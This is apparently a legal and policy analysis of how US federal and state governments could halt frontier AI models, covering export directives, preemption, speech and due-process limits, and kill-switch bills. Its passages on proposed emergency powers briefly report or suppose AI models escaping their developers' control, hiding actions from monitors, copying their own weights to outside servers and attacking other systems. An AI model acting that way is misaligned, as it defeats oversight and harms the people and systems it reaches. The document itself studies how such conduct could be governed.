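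A request is even harder to challenge, because OpenAI would have had to sue over a phone call. The Supreme Court has sometimes ruled against informal government pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), it held that a Rhode Island commission had unconstitutionally censored books by sending distributors "advisory" notices that mentioned possible prosecution. Books are plainly protected speech, but OpenAI would have to show that releasing a model is too. It would also have to explain why it had called its own decision voluntary.

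### Whether export law could stop a training run

A training run inside the United States is not an export if only citizens and permanent residents work on it, so Commerce could not use the deemed-export rule to stop such a run. Commerce could require a license before foreign employees handled the weights or saw the training code, which is where the directive's legal basis is strongest. Commerce could also prevent the company from sending the unfinished model to a data center abroad.

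Suppose Commerce sent such a letter on day 10 of the 56-day run in the earlier example, and a third of the engineers were foreign nationals. Those engineers would have to stop working on the model that day. The chips would keep running, but the remaining staff might struggle to diagnose faults, and the company might pause the run until it had reorganized the work. If the company managed with only American staff, the run would finish perhaps a few weeks late.

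An export control on a model's weights might exclude the foreign researchers best able to make the model safe. Rozenshtein argues that a control on Fable 5's weights could have kept away researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. He also warns that such controls would eventually make it very difficult for American companies to recruit foreign talent.

Commerce would also need to know that the training run was happening. The June order lets companies volunteer information about unfinished models but doesn't require them to. The same limits apply to internal deployment. The June directive restricted internal use by covering Anthropic's foreign employees, but it gave the government no grounds for stopping American employees from using the model.

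### The argument over informal requests

Supporters of the federal approach can point out that under the GPT-5.6 request, the public waited only 13 days, while selected customers had the model and government testers got extra time with it. The export directive was much cruder, since it also cut off organizations that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix their own security flaws. A request can also cover a danger that legislators have not anticipated, and officials can withdraw it as soon as testing ends.

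A source familiar with the situation gave Axios a simpler defense of the intervention. The source said GPT-5.6 was powerful enough that the government wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate, and that this was "what's happening with models of that caliber". That aim is reasonable, but the request worked largely because Lutnick had just shown what could happen to a company that refused, so the advantages of informality depended on a threat.

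Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned about this kind of arrangement in May, before either case. They favored the draft executive order because they thought that without a settled process, the government would get access through back channels, on terms that changed each time. They quote Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called that alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". They also expected that the White House, under pressure, would overreach when a dangerous model appeared, which is roughly how Anthropic saw the events of 12 June.

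They acknowledge that a formal review has drawbacks too. Participants launch later than competitors who don't take part, and officials who help choose early customers can favor some businesses over others. CAISI may also lack the staff to run one. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that companies had released six models in a recent three-month period, and a 90-day review would have had to cover all of them at about the same time.

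Restricting American companies may also achieve less as other models catch up. Nextgov reported that Chinese open-source models were beginning to show cyber abilities similar to those of leading American labs' models. A delay of a few weeks can still be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair their systems, which was one purpose of the June order. A delay is much harder to justify if defenders also lose access to the model, as they did in the Fable case.

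In its statement on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases under "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure, as several proposals now would. If a standard had been published, Anthropic could have tested Fable 5 against it before 9 June, and a judge could have asked whether Commerce held other companies' models to the same standard.

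## Constitutional and federal limits on state orders

A state that ordered a developer to halt a model would probably have to defend the order in federal court within days. No court has yet ruled on such an order, so both sides would have to rely on earlier cases on other subjects, including encryption software, pork and failing banks. California, for example, could order a San Francisco developer not to release a model, either through an injunction under its Unfair Competition Law (UCL) or under a future law that lets an agency act alone. The developer could argue that federal law displaces the order, that the order censors speech or burdens trade between states, or that the state acted without a fair hearing.

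### Preemption

Federal law displaces a state law that conflicts with it or enters a field Congress has reserved. A developer that challenges a state order on this ground needs a federal law to cite. The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress to legislate.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The task force, which has existed since 9 January 2026 according to Baker Botts, can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The order also threatened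 to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws.

An executive order directs federal officials, but it can't cancel a state law. WilmerHale's *White House Issues “One Rule” Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025) explains that state law is generally displaced only if Congress has legislated on the subject or given an agency the power to displace it. Congress twice left AI preemption out of major bills in 2025. The Supreme Court enforced a similar limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), holding that a presidential memorandum could not make Texas courts follow an international court's ruling.

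Federal agencies also face limits on preempting state law. In July 2026, the FTC sought comments on a policy statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a similar statement by the Food and Drug Administration and let a patient sue over a drug label the agency had approved.

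*Wyeth* would also help California if the developer argued that the Commerce Department had already tested and approved the model, as it did with GPT-5.6. The developer could cite *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), in which the Court struck down a Massachusetts law against buying from companies that did business in Burma. But that law interfered with sanctions Congress had authorized, and Congress has not authorized the federal reviews of frontier models.

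The Justice Department first joined a case against a state AI law on 24 April 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. No public report of a federal suit against SB 53 or RAISE had appeared by early December. The equal protection argument would not work against those laws, because it depended on how Colorado's law treated race and sex.

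The administration can also influence states without suing. A frontier AI bill in Utah died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The preemption bills in Congress

Congress could limit state orders by preempting the state laws behind them. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office expected the draft to "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general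 would have enforced the federal version, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

The freeze would have blocked a state law against starting a dangerous training run. A ban on release would have been more likely to survive because it could be treated as a rule about deployment, although a developer could argue that it controlled how companies build models. A UCL suit over false safety claims would probably have survived, because the UCL doesn't specifically regulate AI. But if the federal act had displaced SB 53, California could no longer have based such a suit on a breach of it.

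Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". The draft's daily penalty would have been stronger than California's current one, but the launch in the earlier example would earn about $2.7 million in profit a day, more than twice the maximum fine.

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI laws. The leading House bill is now the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from the same two representatives. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would preserve generally applicable law, and that Trahan proposed on 19 November to let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the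 House in January.

A power to halt a model doesn't obviously fall within any of those areas, though a developer might argue that a rule halting models that fail a required outside test is an auditing rule. Under Trahan's version, a release ban would seem more protective than a law that only requires disclosure. A developer could still argue that a ban makes the public less safe by keeping the model from people who use it to repair security flaws, and someone would have to decide who was right.

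In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants because it accepted that the state's reasons were economic. A moratorium based on safety would have been preempted, because Congress had reserved nuclear safety to the federal government. If Congress reserved frontier AI safety in the same way, California could not halt a model on safety grounds.

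### Whether releasing a model is speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to restrict speech, and developers have started to argue that their models are speech. In its suit against Colorado, xAI claimed that developing a model is an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

Developers who challenge a state order under the First Amendment can cite cases about encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a license before publishing encryption source code online. The court later withdrew that opinion, but another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads a model's weights for that purpose, so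 a developer's claim is stronger for the answers people read. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at that early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

If a release is speech, an order blocking it looks like a prior restraint, which forbids expression before it happens. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A developer could likewise try to show that other models already give the same dangerous help.

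California would reply that its order restricts what the model does, regardless of the ideas it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an injunction against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court held that an order could restrict the program because of the task it performed, as long as the order did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. More recently, a federal judge refused to block California's limits on personalized social media feeds on First Amendment grounds, according to Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*.

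*Corley* is a better fit for a model that breaks into computers by itself than for one that explains how to make a pathogen, because the explanation is dangerous for what it tells the reader. For the second model, California could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court applied a more demanding test and still upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups. But that law banned advice given in coordination with known terrorist groups, whereas most of a model's users would be harmless.

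The state would therefore have a better chance of defending an order that required working safeguards, or limited the model to vetted customers, than one that banned the model completely. It would also have less trouble stopping a training run or an unsafe internal test, since neither communicates anything to the public. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore because of prostitution on the premises, although the First Amendment protected the books it sold. California could make a similar argument about a laboratory whose AI agents keep attacking other companies.

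### Compelled safety reports

A law that requires a company to publish a safety report raises a different First Amendment question because it compels the company to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts apply one of three tests. The most lenient, the *Zauderer* test, allows a state to require factual and uncontroversial statements about a product. The *Central Hudson* test, for commercial speech, requires a substantial public interest and a rule no broader than necessary. Other compelled speech usually faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

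xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers choose between models, and applied *Central Hudson*. But he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) shows in its extracts from the ruling. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

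SB 53 is probably more vulnerable than AB 2013 in one respect, because assessing catastrophic risk involves judgment, unlike reporting plain facts such as a model's release date and supported languages. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because it required them to "opine on" harmful content. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly requires opinions about disasters that may never happen.

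California could answer that SB 53 requires a company to summarize assessments it made under its own framework, not to adopt the state's view of the danger. The Ninth Circuit has suggested that a state may require companies to disclose their existing policies. The judgments in SB 53 reports also concern weapons and cyberattacks, not which opinions people should see online.

If the developer won, California would find it harder to stop a later release. It would lose the public test results it needs to show that a model is dangerous, and perhaps the published framework that a launch might violate. Reports sent privately to Cal OES would be easier to defend, because they don't make the company speak to the public.

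### Trade between the states

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or unduly burden that commerce. A California order would usually treat local and out-of-state developers alike, so the developer's best argument is that the order restricts commerce outside California. If California stopped a release completely, customers in Texas would lose access to a model that their own state allows.

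The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs affected. But the pork law applied only to meat sold in California. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit struck down a California rule that made residents pay artists a royalty when they resold art outside the state. A developer could argue that its sales to Texas customers are like those out-of-state art sales.

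California would answer that it is regulating what a San Francisco company does in San Francisco, including its decision to launch a model. This argument is fairly convincing if the company also trains or runs the model in California, and less so if its servers are elsewhere. New York would have more trouble justifying a nationwide halt against a California company.

A court might also weigh the burden on interstate commerce against the benefits to the state. In the earlier example, a three-month delay costs the company $250 million in profit. If the delay avoids a 1% chance of a $10 billion cyberattack, the expected saving is $100 million, and California's share by population is about $12 million. Those figures favor the company, but under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) the burden on commerce must be "clearly excessive" relative to the local benefits, and one company's lost profit isn't the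 same as a burden on the national market. Judges are also reluctant to put a price on deaths when reviewing safety rules.

An order that blocked only users in California would be the easiest to defend in court. OpenAI did something similar when it blocked Italian users in 2023. But someone in Nevada could still use the model to attack a hospital in Los Angeles, so the order might do little to protect Californians.

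The federal task force might not be able to bring this claim itself. WilmerHale notes that companies and occasionally states have traditionally brought such cases, because they can show economic injury. The task force could avoid that problem by supporting a developer's suit.

### Acting before a hearing

Due process normally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before taking its property or stopping its business. An injunction under the UCL mostly satisfies this, because a judge decides and usually hears both sides first. Due process would be a bigger obstacle if a state agency could stop a model by itself, as Governor Newsom's administration has proposed.

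Courts have long allowed officials to act before holding a hearing in emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let health inspectors seize and destroy rotten poultry without holding one first, since the owner could sue afterward. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), it let federal officials take control of a savings and loan association before a hearing, because a bank can lose its customers' confidence while officials investigate. A developer would object that anyone can recognize rotten meat, whereas experts may disagree for weeks about what a model can do.

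The state could more easily justify acting before a hearing if a company were about to publish the weights of a model it had found dangerous in its own tests, because a hearing the following week would be too late. If the model stayed on the company's servers, the state could wait a day or two for a judge.

Courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act. The company's interest would be large. At the earlier assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, leaving 50,000 chips idle costs $2.4 million a day, or $24 million for a ten-day halt in training. Delaying the example launch for ten days would cost about $27 million in profit. A short halt would not destroy the company's work, though, because it could save a copy of the partly trained model and resume later.

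How soon a hearing follows an order matters as much as the order itself. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately close dangerous mines, partly because it set fairly specific criteria and required officials to answer requests for temporary relief within five days. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court found a horse trainer's 15-day suspension unconstitutional because New York did not guarantee a prompt hearing.

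In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision after regulators suspended a bank president. But a grand jury, which was independent of the agency, had already indicted him. An independent test could serve a similar purpose for a model. Without one, a state would be wise to promise a hearing within days, especially because a 90-day suspension could last for much of a model's commercial life.

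A halt order also needs to state what the company did wrong. In the xAI case, Judge Bernal rejected the claim that "high-level summary" was too vague, partly because AB 2013 lists what the summary must include. A halt order could meet the same standard by naming the model, the failed test and the result that would end the suspension. An order that referred only to "unreasonable risk" would be easier to challenge.

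If courts decided that releasing a model is speech, the state would have to move even faster. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a censor who blocks a film must promptly go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. An agency that halted a model's release might likewise have to present its evidence to a judge within days.

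## Proposed emergency shutdown and pre-release approval powers

Governor Newsom's administration and several groups of lawmakers in Congress want officials to be able to stop a frontier model without first suing its developer. None of their proposals had become law by early December 2026. Most would create an emergency power, under which a company can act freely until an official intervenes. Prior approval has less support in the United States, but China already requires it in practice for chatbots offered to the public.

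### California's November report

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived the "kill switch" idea from SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Five days after the order, Newsom named four outside experts to advise the agencies. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) listed two proposals for them to consider: an emergency shutoff, and independent checkers working inside frontier companies.

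Their report, published on 18 November, recommends that every developer have a verified protocol for containing and shutting down its own models. If a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, the state could order an immediate shutdown, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

Letting the company act first makes sense because its engineers know the system best. But in many emergencies, the company won't have refused to act. It might not know that its model has escaped, as happened to OpenAI in July, or it might insist for days that a fix is almost ready. A statute could deal with stalling by setting a deadline, such as two hours after a warning from the state.

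The California governor's summary of the report doesn't identify the official who would give the order or explain how a company could challenge it. Cal OES is a plausible choice because it already receives incident reports, though it would need staff who could tell a real emergency from a false alarm. Even if the new statute didn't mention court review, a company could probably ask a California judge to set the order aside, but the model might have to stay off until the judge ruled.

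Other recommendations would give officials better information. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Independent auditors would test models at every stage, and the state might assign them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so the labs keep working with them.

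The report also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would be hard to write because a company whose agents propose and run thousands of experiments can say that a human was involved if an employee approves the final design. The report suggests that developers instead disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which is easier to measure. The state could then limit that amount, though companies would argue about which experiments count toward it.

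### From the report to a statute

The legislature would have to pass most of these proposals. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. The California Emergency Services Act, for example, lets a governor issue binding orders during a proclaimed emergency and mentions cyberterrorism as a possible cause of one. A governor might use it against a model that was attacking hospitals, but probably not against one that had only failed a safety test.

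Newsom leaves office in January. In September, his successor, Xavier Becerra, had not committed to the two safety requirements Newsom wanted, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). After winning the election, Becerra pledged to act quickly with the legislature when he took office and to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report and that he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing. Wolffe (2026), in *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, noted that Senator Josh Becker had proposed a bill on the pace of AI development and Senator Jerry McNerney one on safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom would like a special session, but Becerra is more likely than he is to call it. Without a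 special session, a bill passed in the ordinary 2027 session would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it urgent.

### Lieu's kill switch bill

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress. It would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to shut the models down. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence.

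The secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. This includes any case in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if nobody is hurt. It also includes cases in which a model hides its actions from a monitoring system, or causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. But the incident must already have happened, so the secretary could not block a launch just because a model had done alarmingly well on a test of weapons knowledge.

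The incident must also have happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could have cited that exclusion after the Hugging Face attack, because the attack began in a structured test. The government could have answered that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the models had left that environment.

A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order. If the secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, which has no expiry date. Disobeying it could cost $20 million a day, more than seven times the daily profit from the new model in the earlier example.

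Under the bill, a violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a kill switch failed during an emergency, the company could argue that it owed nothing as long as it repaired the switch within a month.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the preemption bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would let officials act earlier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The section would cover any developer that has started a training run of more than 10^26 operations, so Commerce could stop the example lab with almost no revenue. Lieu's bill would not cover that lab, because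 it applies only to companies earning at least $500 million a year from the technology.

Commerce could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. It would normally have to warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and Commerce would have to make a new finding to renew it. If a final order followed a provisional one, the halt could last 135 days before any renewal, more than twice the time needed to train the example model.

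In return, companies would get much more protection than they had in June, when Commerce used export law against Anthropic. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. A company could ask for an expedited hearing, where Commerce would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still try to avoid that limit by describing its concern as espionage or foreign access.

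Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Department. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the act as "still a visibility bill at heart", but one with strong enforcement powers.

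The act could also deprive California of information it would need to use its shutdown power. The act's preemption clause probably covers the mandatory testing and the 48-hour deadline in Newsom's plan. California might then keep the power to stop a model but have to rely on the federal government or whistleblowers to learn when to use it.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like Lieu's bill, it will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

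### The Senate draft and the SAFE AI outline

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. The bill would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. Companies could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. That choice matters because the tester would produce most of the evidence for blocking a model.

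The draft would also override state AI laws. Two days after Stan's article, 20 organizations sent senators a letter, published by ARI (2026), asking them to let states go further than federal law. The organizations also wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the bill's text.

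| Proposal | Trigger | Decision stopped | Authority | Speed | Review | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California report | An emergency that the company refuses to contain | Running the model; a separate power caps self-improvement | The state, with no official named | Immediate | Left open in the governor's summary | Would be state law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Running the model and giving customers access | Homeland Security | No hearing required first | Reconsideration, then the D.C. Circuit | Leaves state safety laws in place |
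| Senate draft | The government judges a model unsafe | Release | Under negotiation | Not yet settled | Federal court | Overrides state AI laws |
| SAFE AI outline | A serious and immediate danger | Left open in the announcement | Left open in the announcement | Left open in the announcement | Promises due process | States may go further |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | Development, deployment or internal use | Commerce | No notice required in the most urgent cases | Expedited hearing, then federal court | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |

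### China's approval before launch

China's interim measures, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for public generative AI services, such as chatbots, that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, a company can't launch such a service openly until the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, accepts the filing, although this isn't called a license in the rules.

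The company assesses the service itself or hires an assessor, then submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, which passes them to Beijing. A February 2024 technical standard, since replaced by a similar national one, lists 31 risks to assess, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and copyright infringement. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When assessors put 1,000 of them to the model, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. Assessors also check samples of the training data.

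The measures set no deadline for the whole review. The first services passed about two weeks after the rules took effect, but the *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that one company had failed its first attempt without a clear explanation and needed months to pass. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, or more than four a week. A government can evidently run prior approval on a large scale if it is willing to reduce its concerns to test questions with pass marks.

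Those concerns are mostly about what a chatbot tells people. The 2024 standard advised companies to watch for models that deceive humans, copy themselves or help make weapons, but set no pass mark for any of these behaviors. The measures also exclude models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without this approval. The review covers the service rather than the weights, and Chinese companies have published the weights of many powerful models.

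### Whether the United States should require approval

In 2023, OpenAI publicly advocated licensing powerful frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS. Licensing has lost support since then, but some American proposals come close to it. A 2025 Senate bill, summarized in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would prohibit deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in a federal testing program. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to give the program whatever it requested, including code and weights, so the government would have this evidence before launch. However, the bill would require developers only to take part in the tests, which is a weaker condition than passing them.

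A proposed California ballot initiative would create a commission to certify companies' protection plans every year and review notices of planned increases in AI capability, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. The commission could delay those increases in limited circumstances and issue emergency orders.

The main technical objection to approval is that nobody knows how to show that a frontier model is safe. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that testers can learn a great deal about a model but still can't tell when they have tested enough. An agency in that position might approve models on weak evidence, giving the public false confidence, or hold them back indefinitely.

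Supporters of approval can reply that the company is just as ignorant when it decides to launch, and that requiring approval only makes it wait until it has a better case. The objection is much weaker against an emergency power. To stop a model, officials need evidence of a particular danger, such as a test in which the model broke into a hospital's network, but they don't need to prove that every other model is safe.

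Opponents also worry that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. China's own system shows that a country can review products before launch and still have a strong AI industry. But China doesn't use that system to stop training runs, so it offers little evidence about how doing so would affect the industry.

### What counts as an emergency

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this means the risk only has to exist now, even if the deaths could be years away. A developer would argue that "imminent" must add a further requirement, and a judge might well agree. Commerce would then have to show that a disaster was close, which is very hard for a model that no customer has used.

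Suppose a company is a week from launching a new model, and its own tests show that the model helps users make a pathogen and that the model's safeguards often fail. Homeland Security could not act under Lieu's bill, because no covered incident has occurred. California could act only if this counted as an emergency and the company refused to contain the model. Commerce would have the best chance of stopping the launch under the FRONTIER Act, but the company could argue that an epidemic would require several unlikely steps after the launch.

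Anthropic has reportedly given lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action to imminent catastrophic risks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* put the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics accused the company of letting technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. The criticism is partly unfair, because SB 53 uses similar figures and they refer to potential harm, so the government would not have to wait for deaths to occur. But the critics are right that a high threshold leaves gaps, since a model likely to disable one hospital and kill ten patients would fall below it.

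Legislators could reduce uncertainty by naming some triggers in advance, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server. Officials would also need a general power to act on unlisted dangers, with a shorter time limit and a higher burden of proof.

### Finding a training run

Officials can order a training run stopped only if they know about it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register, but the example lab has too little revenue to count as large, so Commerce could stop the lab's run but might not hear of it until the model was finished.

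Officials could look for other signs of a training run, such as electricity use. The 50,000 chips in the earlier example would draw about 35 megawatts at full power, before cooling, or about as much as 30,000 American homes. A power company would notice that, but couldn't tell from electricity use whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers of an old one. A company could also divide the run among several data centers. Cloud providers and chip sellers know more about who is using large clusters, so officials would probably learn more by requiring them to report their biggest customers than from satellite photographs or electricity bills. The simplest rule would be to require notice from every developer planning a run above the threshold, with a penalty large enough that hiding one wouldn't be worth the risk.

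### Models that others depend on

By the time an emergency occurs, hospitals, banks and power companies may be using the model for important work, so switching it off could cause some of the harm the order was meant to prevent. Under Lieu's bill, officials would be asked to consider this risk when they write their rules. Companies might instead slow a model down, disable one dangerous ability, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. Anthropic's older models kept running during the June shutdown, which probably helped many of its customers, but an older model may have the same flaw as the one being shut down.

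Companies and their customers would also need to practice for a shutdown. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks whether anyone has ever tested the shutdown procedure. A yearly drill in which a company moved its most sensitive customers to a backup would show where the plan fails and make officials less afraid to order a shutdown.

These powers would not help with weights that are already public, so Commerce would have to use the FRONTIER Act before a company published them. Lieu's definition of a covered company requires it to offer the model through a hosted service or something similar, so a company that only posted weights for download might not be covered. The powers also would not be enough to stop a model that had copied itself to an outside server, because officials would need the server owner's help.

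### Mistaken and political orders

Officials will sometimes stop a model that would have done no harm. In the earlier example, a 45-day launch delay costs the company about $120 million in profit. If the delay would certainly prevent a $1 billion disaster, it is worth ordering when the chance of that disaster without the delay is above 12%. For a $10 billion disaster, the threshold is 1.2%. This calculation leaves out losses to customers and the possibility that a delay only postpones the harm. Still, requiring proof that a catastrophe is more likely than not would probably block many worthwhile orders.

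Halting training for the same 45 days would waste $108 million worth of chip time, unless the company used the chips for something else.

Lieu's bill offers no compensation to a company that turns out to have been harmless. Compensation would be fairer and might make companies quicker to obey, but it could make officials hesitate in a real emergency. Time limits and a fast hearing are probably better protection, and the FRONTIER Act is stronger than Lieu's bill on both.

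Political misuse is harder to prevent. A president could threaten a company that had criticized the administration, and a governor seeking higher office could stop a model to look tough. Written findings help a judge spot a pretext, and a published test that applied to every company would also help.

Officials could also abuse the power by not using it. If Commerce ignored a warning about a company with friends in the White House, nobody could easily challenge that in court, since under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) judges generally don't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The FRONTIER Act requires Commerce to send Congress every order it issues. This safeguard would be better if Commerce also had to report every referral it declined to act on.

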